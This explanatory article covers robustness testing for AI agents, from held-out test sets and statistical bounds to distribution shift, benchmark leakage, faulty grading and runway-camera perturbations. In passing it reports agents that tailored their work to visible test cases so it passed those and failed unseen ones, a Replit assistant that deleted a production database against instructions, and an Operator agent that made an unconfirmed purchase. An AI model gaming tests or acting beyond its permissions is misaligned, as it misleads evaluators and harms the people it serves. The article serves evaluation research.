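# Robustness requirements for AI agents: testing behaviour beyond a held-out test set

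## What a held-out test set measures

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. A robustness requirement is a testable statement of what an agent must do under a named range of adverse conditions, such as a vague instruction, a tool that fails or a database whose format has changed. Developers write these requirements because their usual evidence about an agent, its score on a held-out test set of cases kept out of training and tuning, only estimates how it will do on new cases of the same sort. Statistical methods can measure how good that estimate is, assuming that the test cases and the new cases come from the same source, which may not be true in deployment.

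### Agents, episodes and two examples

The model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or sometimes the harness), gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop of steps. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to look up an order, and the scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's next input. An episode is one whole attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the state the agent leaves things in.

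In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy (refunds within 30 days, to the original card), calls the payment tool and replies.

The second example is a camera system that finds a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that the Swiss company Daedalean built and studied with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. One neural network finds the runway in the image from a forward-looking camera, a second measures the runway's outline, and ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

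The camera system is simpler to test than an agent. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that Daedalean's networks stay fixed in flight and always give the same output for the same input. An agent usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can end differently each time. Its actions also change what it reads later. After it pays a refund, for example, the account looks different. Even for cameras, testing the network alone does not show whether the aircraft is safe, because the network interacts with other components and with its surroundings. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre line after touchdown. For an agent, the corresponding unit to test is the model together with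 its scaffold and tools.

### Why developers keep the test cases apart

Machine-learning developers commonly divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to compare candidate versions, often many times. They then use the test set to evaluate the version they choose.

The separation guards against a model memorising its training cases and doing badly on everything else. The validation set catches this at first, but every choice a developer bases on its results fits the system to it a little more, and Balduzzi and colleagues treat repeated evaluation on it as a form of training. They would keep the test set away from the developers and, ideally, have another team build it from the requirements. Their own project left out the test set because the system was still in design. Many agent developers never train the model and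 instead edit prompts, tool descriptions and scaffold code. They still fit the agent to the cases used to evaluate it when they read the failures and patch the prompt until those cases pass.

How the data is split also matters. Balduzzi and colleagues made one validation set from random frames, some of which were nearly identical to training frames from a fraction of a second earlier. They expected scores on it to be close to training scores. Other sets held back whole landing approaches, and one held back runways absent from training, which is the harder and more informative test. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of about 110,000 synthetic runway images, divides the data by airport, roughly half for training and half for testing, so that no test runway appears in training. Its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system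 should work, includes only optimal weather, so a good score on the test half is evidence about unfamiliar airports on clear days.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows what a held-out test can catch in agents. The researchers asked coding agents to build other agents from a written requirement, for example a translator for scientific PDFs. The coding agent saw the requirement and two sample cases, and could submit its work up to ten times for scoring on those two. It then handed over a frozen program, which the researchers ran on six cases the coding agent had never seen. Automatic checks gave zero to a program that crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing readable. An AI model scored the remaining outputs from 0 to 100 against a rubric. Because it could give partial credit, an average of 10 does not mean that one case in ten succeeded.

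Eleven of the fifty builds scored at least 90 on the two visible samples at the end of development. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them was a 2,073-line script for database analysis that searched each request for phrases from the two samples and ran queries written for those samples. It stopped after a hundredth of a second on five of the six unseen requests, with the message "Unknown case type: None".

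The fall from 90 to 9.9 probably overstates how much the builders had fitted their work to the samples. Wang and colleagues chose the unseen cases partly to test clauses of the requirement that the visible pair did not cover, so passing them also required more. Their optimisation tasks, in which coding agents improved an existing agent, give a cleaner comparison because both sets of cases came from the same pool. Over 25 runs, the selected version gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In 14 of those runs, the coding agents had tailored their work to the visible cases. Picking the best-scoring version on as few as ten cases also added to the apparent gain, because part of the best version's lead is luck.

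### How close the score comes to the true rate

Luck of this kind has a known size. Suppose a test set holds n cases and the agent gets one attempt at each. Let p be the success rate it would have over all the cases it will meet in use, and p̂ the rate in the test. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

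Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for the margin gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). The margin is about 4.3 percentage points either way with 1,000 cases, and about 19 with 50. If the refund agent handles 920 of 1,000 test requests correctly, its true rate lies between 87.7% and 96.3%, at that level of confidence. If it handles 46 of 50 correctly, also 92%, its true rate could be anywhere between 73% and 100%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

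The bound is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true rate is. For a rate near 92%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.7 points on 1,000 cases. The bound requires no knowledge of how the agent works, but the developers must have finished the agent before seeing any results from the test. If they run 100 finished versions on the same 1,000 cases and report the best, the bound's margin must cover all 100 and widens to 6.4 points. If they rewrite the agent after reading its failures, this calculation no longer applies.

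The result depends on the assumption that the tester draws the test cases independently of one another and from the same distribution as the cases the agent will meet in use. Balduzzi and colleagues say that any guarantee about unseen data needs "explicit and strong assumptions about the input data space".

Test cases can easily fail to be independent. Balduzzi and colleagues gathered about 20,000 frames in their flight tests in Florida, filming some 40 approaches of about 90 seconds each at six frames a second. If someone tested on such a collection and counted every frame as a separate case, Hoeffding's margin would be one percentage point. Counting each approach as one case would give a margin of 21 points. The right margin depends on how alike the frames within an approach are. Since 25 of the approaches led to a single runway, even 40 may overstate the number of independent cases if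 the question is about runways in general. The same problem arises when a tester makes 1,000 refund requests by rewording 50 originals.

The bound can't be applied to the 9.9 because of the second half of the assumption, that the test cases resemble those in use. Wang and colleagues picked their six cases per task for coverage rather than sampling them from any customer's workload. The result is a good reason to reject those eleven programs, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would work for a given customer.

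Grader mistakes can also make p̂ differ from the true success rate, because p̂ measures how often the grader marks episodes as correct. Adding more cases doesn't fix this. OpenAI's *Separating Signal from Noise Coding Evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject working code because it lacks details the prompt didn't specify, while others have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

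### Accuracy and four other properties

A test score measures accuracy, the share of cases the agent gets right. People loosely use the terms robustness, reliability, safety and security for much of what accuracy leaves out. In *New Paper*, a post announcing their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the industry lacks even a good definition of reliability. A single refund is enough to show how the terms differ. A customer bought a $40 kettle twelve days ago, it arrived broken, and the shop's policy entitles the customer to a refund.

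The agent is right on this case if it refunds $40 to the original card. It is robust if it still does so when conditions aren't normal, such as when the customer writes "kettle's dead, want my cash back" and gives no order number, the order database returns its dates in a new format, or the payment tool times out on the first call. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the paper that the post announced, measures robustness to wording, to the environment and to faults separately, since an agent may handle one and fail on another.

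In their scheme, robustness is one part of reliability. Another is consistency, meaning that ten identical requests about the kettle end the same way. One measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. A third part is predictability. If the agent reports low confidence on the cases it is about to get wrong, staff can check those and leave the rest alone. Accuracy is the same for an agent that always fails on gift orders and one that fails equally often at random, though the shop could easily work around the first.

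Rabanser and colleagues also count safety as part of reliability. They define safety narrowly, as how much harm the agent does when it breaks the limits set for it. If the agent sends the $40 to the wrong card, pays $4,000, or deletes the order record, an accuracy score counts one failure in each case, regardless of the harm. They keep safety out of their overall average for a similar reason, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still average well.

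Security concerns deliberate attacks. An attacker might doctor a photograph of an intact kettle to make it look broken, or hide an instruction to the agent in the text of a complaint. Attackers look for any input that works and then use it repeatedly, so the failure rate among ordinary customers is a poor measure of the danger. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements and consider only natural variation and accidental faults.

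### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it encounters in use. If x is a case and y is the correct response to it, a test set samples the joint distribution P(x, y). This distribution can be factored as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), and textbooks name the main kinds of shift after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(x), changes while the right answer to any given case stays the same. For example, fog over a runway changes the images but not the runway's position. For the shop, the shift might come in January, when people return presents and have no order number to quote. If the agent has a true rate of 92% on the old kind of message, and the new kind now makes up a tenth of the traffic, its rate in use could be anywhere from 82.8% to 92.8%. The result depends on how it handles the new kind,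 so testing another 10,000 cases of the old kind would not narrow that range.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer is correct, P(y), while the cases belonging to each answer look the same as before. Suppose the agent is right on 95% of requests that deserve a refund and 60% of those that don't. If nine in ten requests deserve a refund, it scores 91.5%. If the shop becomes known as generous and that share falls to six in ten, the agent scores 81%, even though it treats each request as it did before.

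Concept shift changes P(y|x), the right answer for a given input. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, a kettle returned on day 20 no longer qualifies for a refund. The customers' messages look the same as before, so an agent with the old rule in its prompt can't detect the change from them. An agent that reads the current policy in every episode may adapt, but the old test set would then mark its correct refusal as wrong, because the answer key still lists a refund.

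These definitions suit the camera system better than the agent. The camera system's input comes from outside, whereas most of what an agent reads during an episode comes from its tools and the results of its own earlier steps. If the payment service renames a field, every episode that reaches the payment step changes, even though customers are writing the same messages as before. An early mistake can also lead the agent into a situation that no test episode contained. A tester who samples opening messages from real traffic therefore matches how real episodes start, but may match little of what follows.

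## Why a passing score is not enough for a deployed agent

A shop whose refund agent handles 92% of its test requests correctly may want to put the agent to work on that evidence alone. The case against doing so rests on five premises:

1. The cases an agent meets in use differ from the cases in its test.
2. Two agents with the same test score can behave very differently under conditions that the test left out.
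3. An average success rate counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as one failure each.
4. Leaked answers and faulty grading can push a score away from the true success rate.
5. An agent's early error changes what it reads later, so a test with fixed inputs misses some failures.

If these premises hold, a passing score tells us about cases like those in the test but does not establish how the agent will behave under other conditions. The most serious objection to the first two premises is that models that do well on an ordinary test often do well under changed conditions too.

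### Cases in use differ from test cases

Deployment conditions will differ from test conditions, since shops change their policies and customers change their habits. How much this lowers performance depends on the task. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering jobs, gave agents a set of example cases to work with, then scored the finished work on those examples and on hidden cases, using the same formula. On eight software tasks, scores on the examples averaged 20.1 points higher than scores on the hidden cases. On five physical engineering tasks, the gap was 13.0 points. Part of each gap probably comes from agents fitting their work to the examples, and part may come from the hidden cases being harder. Neither gap includes any change in performance between the hidden cases and work with real customers.

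A developer can narrow the gap between testing and deployment by sampling test cases from live traffic and replacing them regularly. This should work fairly well for the wording of refund requests, since this month's messages resemble last month's. It works badly for a payment service that fails one day a year, because the samples may not include that day, and it can't cover a change that hasn't happened yet. Adding more cases of the same kind may not help much either. Wang and colleagues tried giving their coding agents more development cases and instructing them to test their work, but results on the unseen cases stayed low under every condition.

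### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that these differences do not hurt every system alike, so a developer cannot rely on the ordinary test to pick the best one. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Because the data leave open which rule the model learns, incidental choices such as the starting values determine it.

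Underspecification causes copies of one model trained on the same data to end up with different faults. In a better-known problem, the training data contain a clue that works there but fails elsewhere, and the copies tend to share the same fault. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A model would need the ink to get the best possible test score, so every well-trained copy would tend to rely on it.

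To show this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection, and varied only its final stage of training. They tested every copy on two stress tests. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs, here at the highest intensity, and ObjectNet shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings. The table gives each group's average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

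| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The ResNet copies scored nearly the same on unaltered photographs, but the spread between their scores was more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. If that spread was roughly bell-shaped, most copies scored between 15% and 24% on those. Scores on unaltered photographs didn't help predict which copies would do well on corrupted ones, since their correlation with each corruption score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Doing well on one corruption also didn't predict doing well on another.

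The spread among the ResNet copies was much smaller than the effect of pixelation, which lowered their average score by 56 points, and changes in brightness produced almost no spread. Someone could have used the ordinary scores to choose correctly between ResNet and BiT for every row of the table, but would have been guessing among the 50 ResNet copies. The researchers found something similar in a medical system, where ten copies of a network that grades retinal photographs differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

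Agent developers often choose among prompts, scaffolds and models with nearly tied scores, though they rarely train fifty copies of one model. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents built on 15 models five rewordings of each task that kept its meaning, and found that the effect of rewording varied substantially between models. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming, data and tool-use tasks. Agents with high accuracy were often severely inconsistent, and agents that coped with reworded instructions were brittle when the task's surroundings changed, for instance when functions in the code were renamed. The evidence from these two studies is less direct than that from the ResNet experiment, which held the test score fixed while varying everything else.

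### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

The comparison of ResNet with BiT fits a pattern that counts against the argument. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and sizes, and tested them both on data like their training data and on shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies lay almost exactly on a line:

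Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

The constants a and b depend on the shift. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger change than going from 50% to 51%. The line accounted for 99.0% of the variation among 790 models when the shift was simulated fog, and for 98.4% among 162 models when it was satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line and rarely off it.

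The fog result is encouraging for the runway camera, although the images were tiny photographs of animals and vehicles with fog added by software. If the pattern held everywhere, a developer could make a system more robust just by raising its ordinary score, and could choose between systems on that score alone.

Even when models follow this line, their accuracy under the shift can be lower than their ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues illustrated their theory with a slope of 0.7 and no constant term. With those values, a model with 92% ordinary accuracy would get about 84% under the shift, and would need about 98% on the ordinary test to get 92% under the shift. Developers can't find a and b from the ordinary test alone, so someone has to measure several models under the shift. Developers can then use the line to estimate how other models would perform under that shift from their ordinary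 accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also reported shifts where ordinary and shifted accuracy did not follow a clear line. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test tumour detection, the shifted images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on that hospital's images. The line also fit poorly for random noise, accounting for 44% of the variation. That rose to 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. Their theory, which they proved for a simple kind of classifier, assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the model learned, so it does not cover a change that removes a clue the model relies on.

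The line and the ResNet experiment are compatible. A line fitted to models with widely varying accuracy can separate a weak model from a strong one and still be useless for separating fifty models that all score 75.9%. Agents on a developer's shortlist are more like those fifty models, since their scores tend to be close together.

### Shifts that reverse the ranking

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later found, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, that a better ordinary score sometimes went with a worse score under shift. They returned to the tissue images and retrained only the last layer of ten networks, making versions of each with between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, versions that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The effect was slight with ordinary training and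 became obvious when they added a method that makes versions rely on different features. It was no longer visible when they pooled all ten networks and kept only versions with the same number of passes. Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the effect because they sampled models in this way. Of five other datasets, four showed inverse patterns to some extent.

The correlation between test score and performance in deployment can turn negative when a pattern that helps in one setting misleads in another. Suppose the shop's developers tune their prompt to rely on the order number, which nearly every test message includes. Each adjustment raises the test score. If they choose the version with the highest score, they get the one that does worst in January, when people return presents without an order number. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that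 noisy data together with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative.

An average over shifted data can also hide subsets on which models that are better overall do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a different source. Across models, accuracy on X-rays like those used in training had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the new X-rays. The researchers then used an algorithm to search the new X-rays for a subset on which this relation reversed, and found one of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

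The algorithm looked for reversals, so these figures don't show how often a developer would run into one. But the finding isn't just an accident of the search, since the researchers checked each subset on models that weren't used to choose it, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The extent also varied, and in one collection of drawings and photographs only 250 of 3,929 images showed a clear reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote that the positive trend is often a product of pooling, then softened this in a later version to say that it can be. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that popular benchmarks show the trend because they omit the shifts that would do harm.

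The trend is common, so a good ordinary score is encouraging, but it is unreliable enough that a developer needs to check whether it holds for the shift at hand. It is harder still to apply to agents. These experiments used models that give one answer to one input, and most of the models had learned from a single dataset. Agents run on language models with very broad pretraining, and Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different trend line. Agents also face different sorts of changes, such as a payment tool that starts returning errors rather than fog in a photograph.

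### Failures of unequal cost

Even a test score that perfectly predicted an agent's average performance would not measure how much harm its failures cause. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit, a company that sells tools for building software. The assistant deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. They also cite OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase its user had not confirmed.

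An agent with a higher score can still be more expensive to deploy if its failures cost more. Suppose agent A fails on 80 of a shop's 1,000 requests, and each failure takes $5 of staff time to fix, or $400 in total. Agent B fails on 20. Nineteen of those failures also cost $5 each, but in the other one B deletes the order records, which cost $50,000 to restore. B scores 98% and A scores 92%, but B's failures cost the shop $50,095, over a hundred times as much as A's.

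A developer might respond by weighting each failure by its harm, but this helps only as far as the weights are right. Rabanser and colleagues count a minor violation as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, so four minor violations weigh as much as one severe one. Few shop owners would consider four minor violations as bad as a deleted database. Even with the right weights, a test of ordinary size may contain no example of a severe but rare failure.

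How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. If it only drafts replies for staff to approve, or if the payment tool refuses refunds larger than the order price, most failures do little harm and an average describes them fairly well. In customer-service tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models rarely committed severe violations and that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

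### Leaked answers and faulty grading

The score itself can also be unreliable, as SWE-bench Verified shows. It is a fixed set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. Each task requires a repair, which automatic tests then check. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and had stopped reporting scores on it by February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

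A passing score is not enough partly because models have seen some test answers during training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's repair, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

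It is hard to tell how much the leaks raised scores. A benchmark that keeps adding new tasks gives some indication, because a model can't have trained on a repair written after its training ended. Raj and colleagues report success rates of about 77% for leading models on SWE-bench in February 2026 and 36% on SWE-bench-Live, a continuously updated variant. Leakage may not explain the whole 41-point difference, since the newer tasks may be harder and the two figures may come from different models or scaffolds. Testing one agent on tasks of similar difficulty from before and after its model's training cutoff would give a cleaner comparison.

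OpenAI's second reason was faulty grading. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark). Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for fixes to faults that the description left out. Such flaws lower the score of an agent that does the job properly. They also increase the advantage a model gets from leaks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the required name.

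Answer keys for customer-service agents can be wrong too. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to act on a database. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited τ-bench and published corrected tasks. In one airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, yet the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

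The audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A faultless agent marked wrong on all 24 would have scored 52% on the full set. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the clean set than on the full set. Their confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

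Grading errors can therefore hide ability as well as exaggerate it, so a low score on a faulty test is a poor reason to reject an agent. The shop can avoid most leaks by keeping its test requests private, but errors in the answer key are harder to remove. Three experts independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet some faulty tasks remained. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI then recommended as a replacement, also had many broken tasks.

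### Errors that change later inputs

A private test with a perfect answer key can still miss failures if it gives the agent fixed inputs. Suppose the shop records its staff handling ten-step episodes well, then shows the agent each recording up to every step and asks for the next action. The agent chooses correctly 98% of the time. If its errors were independent and it could never recover from one, it would complete 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the episodes. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the test measured the agent only on histories without mistakes. If the agent looks up the wrong order, it then reads the wrong customer's details, and the test doesn't cover what it does next.

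An early error is more likely to ruin the episode if the agent doesn't notice it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of agents that run commands and edit files, distinguishes commands that produce an error message from silent failures, in which an action appears to succeed but does something the agent didn't intend. An agent can recover after an error message, but a silent failure gives neither the agent nor a later check any warning, so every subsequent step may rest on the mistake.

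Cuadron and colleagues measured which departures from a successful run most reduce an agent's chance of success. They divided actions on τ-bench into those that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only gather information. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind the agent took than in a successful reference run, and estimated how these mismatches affected the odds of success. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each additional mismatch multiplied the odds by 0.04 for state-changing actions and by 0.81 for information-gathering actions. If an agent started with an 80% chance of success, one state-changing mismatch would lower it to about 14%, and one information-gathering mismatch to about 76%. The two other models showed the same contrast, though it was weaker on retail tasks. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps.

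This contrast comes partly from the benchmark's design, because τ-bench grades an agent largely on the final state of the database. The count also misses a refund of the wrong amount, because the number of actions stays the same. Still, the result suggests that a score averaged over steps would be misleading, since an agent could get nearly every lookup right and still fail most of its tasks because of a few wrong writes. Cuadron and colleagues also found that errors became more frequent as an episode's record grew longer and agents acted on outdated constraints. A test of isolated early steps would not reveal this pattern.

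This premise applies much less to tests, such as τ-bench, that run whole episodes and make the agent deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. But these tests still start from a chosen set of situations, usually with working tools, and a single run follows only one of the paths the agent might take.

Similarly, engineers can replay recorded frames to test whether the runway camera's network finds the runway, because its answers don't alter the recording. Once its output helps to steer the aircraft, an error in its position estimate changes the next frames, so engineers need a simulator or a flight to see the result.

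### What a pass establishes

A passing score is still necessary. Suppose 90% of requests arrive under ordinary conditions and the agent succeeds on 60% of those. Even if it never failed on the other 10%, it would succeed on only 64% overall. A low score on a sound test of ordinary requests is therefore enough to rule the agent out, regardless of how it performs on stress tests. A passing score doesn't show that the agent is reliable overall, because failures on the other 10% can still bring its overall success rate well below its rate on ordinary requests.

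The score is also useful for choosing between versions, even when it overstates their quality. In *OWE-Bench*, picking the attempt with the best score on the visible cases raised the hidden score over a random pick by 10.4 points on physical engineering tasks and 4.9 points on software tasks. Those gains were 71% and 34% of the gain from a perfect choice. But because rankings can reverse under some shifts, it makes sense to keep several passing versions and compare them under the conditions that matter, rather than keep only the top scorer.

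Even a very high score does not make these further tests unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues consider the possibility that users would tolerate failures of any kind if an agent were accurate enough. For high-stakes work without supervision, they put the required accuracy at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. An agent would also have to be that accurate in actual use. If a tenth of its requests arrive under other conditions, an agent that succeeds on 99.9% of ordinary requests could fail all the others and have an overall success rate of only 89.9%. The developer has to test it under those other conditions to find out whether its rate is that low.

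## The runway example: fog, glare and camera shake

Nobody can test a requirement that a landing camera "works in bad weather", because it doesn't specify how bad the weather may be or what counts as working. Vision engineers make it testable by stating the range of conditions and rating the severity of each disturbance on a numeric scale. They then increase the severity and compare the system's output with a known correct answer. Much of this method also works for agents, though agent tests often lack both a severity scale and a known correct answer.

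### The stated range of conditions

Engineers took the idea of an operational design domain from standards for self-driving cars. In LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues define it mostly by geometry. The aircraft must be between 6,000 and 280 metres from the threshold (the near end of the runway), within 3 degrees of the centreline, and on a descent path of between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. Because the sideways and vertical limits are angles, the permitted space narrows towards the runway. The aircraft can be 314 metres off the centreline at 6,000 metres, but only 15 metres off at 280 metres. The maximum bank angle also falls, from 30 degrees at the far end to 10 degrees near the runway.

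Numerical limits also let a tester check what happens just outside them. Bougacha and colleagues marked a runway as near the boundary if some parameter was between one and two times its limit. A detector trained to find only the runways inside the domain still found 4,632 of the 8,178 near-boundary ones. A second detector, trained on both groups, found 7,808. The second detector scored lower when the test counted only runways inside the domain, because that test treats a near-boundary detection as a false alarm.

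Fog is untested because the domain is restricted to optimal weather. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that the first LARD used Google Earth Studio, which could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the researchers restricted the domain to clear daylight. LARD 2.0 added two flight simulators that can render weather, but Bougacha and colleagues kept the restriction to make images from all five of their sources easier to compare.

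The domain of Daedalean's landing system includes weather and light. Balduzzi and colleagues require visibility of more than 4 kilometres and a sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. The system has to find the runway from 0.3 to 2 nautical miles away, or about 560 to 3,700 metres, so the minimum visibility is slightly more than the greatest distance at which it has to work.

Cappi and colleagues suggest translating weather into ranges of image properties, such as contrast and brightness, so that engineers can work out which images to test for a given visibility limit. Each airport can have its own distribution if necessary, since Toulouse and Montreal have different weather. They add that engineers must justify the translation, for example with a physical model of the disturbance.

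### Modelling each disturbance

Fog scatters some of the runway's light away before it reaches the camera, and scatters daylight from elsewhere into the camera's view. The standard model gives the brightness I of each pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β measures how thick the fog is. The value t is the share of the object's light that gets through.

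Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), J is 0.9 for the runway's markings and 0.2 for its asphalt, and A is 0.8 for the fog. If β is 0.001 per metre, 5% of the light gets through 3,000 metres of fog. Meteorologists would say this fog has a visibility of about 3 kilometres.

For a near runway, 280 metres away, t is 0.76. The markings appear at 0.88 and the asphalt at 0.35, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.70 to 0.53, but the runway is still easy to see. For a far runway, 6,000 metres away, t is 0.0025 and both surfaces appear at almost exactly 0.80. They differ by only 0.0017, less than half of one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image, so the image contains almost no trace of the markings for any detector to find.

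The fog's own brightness cancels out when we subtract one surface from another at the same distance:

I₁ − I₂ = t·(J₁ − J₂)

The loss of contrast therefore depends on β multiplied by d. The same fog can hide the runway completely at the start of an approach and be mild at the end, so a realistic simulation needs the distance to each part of the scene.

Glare adds light, and a pixel can't record more than its maximum. A simple model is I = min(1, J + g), where J is the brightness without glare and g is the added light. With g at 0.3, the markings would rise from 0.9 to 1.2 but the camera records 1, while the asphalt rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The difference falls from 0.7 to 0.5. With g at 0.8, both surfaces reach the maximum and the difference disappears. Software can stretch the weak contrast in a foggy image, but it can't restore a difference that saturation has removed. In real images g is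 largest near the sun. A camera that shortens its exposure to avoid saturation also darkens the rest of the picture.

Camera shake moves the scene across the sensor while the shutter is open. The recorded image is the average of all these positions, so each point blurs along the camera's path. Shake also moves the runway within the frame, which can be the larger effect. LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so turning the camera by 1 degree moves a runway near the centre by about 15 pixels. That is about twice the width of a 45-metre-wide runway seen from 6,000 metres, which spans only about 7 pixels.

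If the camera turns at 6 degrees per second and each exposure lasts 5 milliseconds, the blur in one image is about half a pixel. If the camera takes six frames a second, as Daedalean's does, the runway moves 15 pixels between frames.

If a tester shifts the image, the runway outline in the answer key must shift with it, or a detector that finds the runway perfectly will fail. The later stages of a landing system need a different check. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a system whose last stage finds the aircraft's position by matching key points in the image to the runway's known coordinates. If the camera turns but stays in the same place, the correct key points shift but the correct position doesn't change.

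### Raising the severity step by step

In a severity sweep, a tester applies one disturbance at increasing strength and records how performance falls. An early version was ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019 with a few fixed levels of each corruption. Fixed levels show how often a model fails at each one, but *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) points out that they don't show the level at which it starts to fail.

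Current tools let testers choose their own steps. Kitware, an American software company, developed the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) as part of a testing programme run by the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The toolkit can simulate conditions including haze, lens flare, vibration, poor focus and water drops on the lens. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis used it to add haze to one drone photograph, raising the setting from 0 to 2.7 in 30 steps. The detector's score fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at about 2.5, but small and distant objects had already disappeared by about 1.0.

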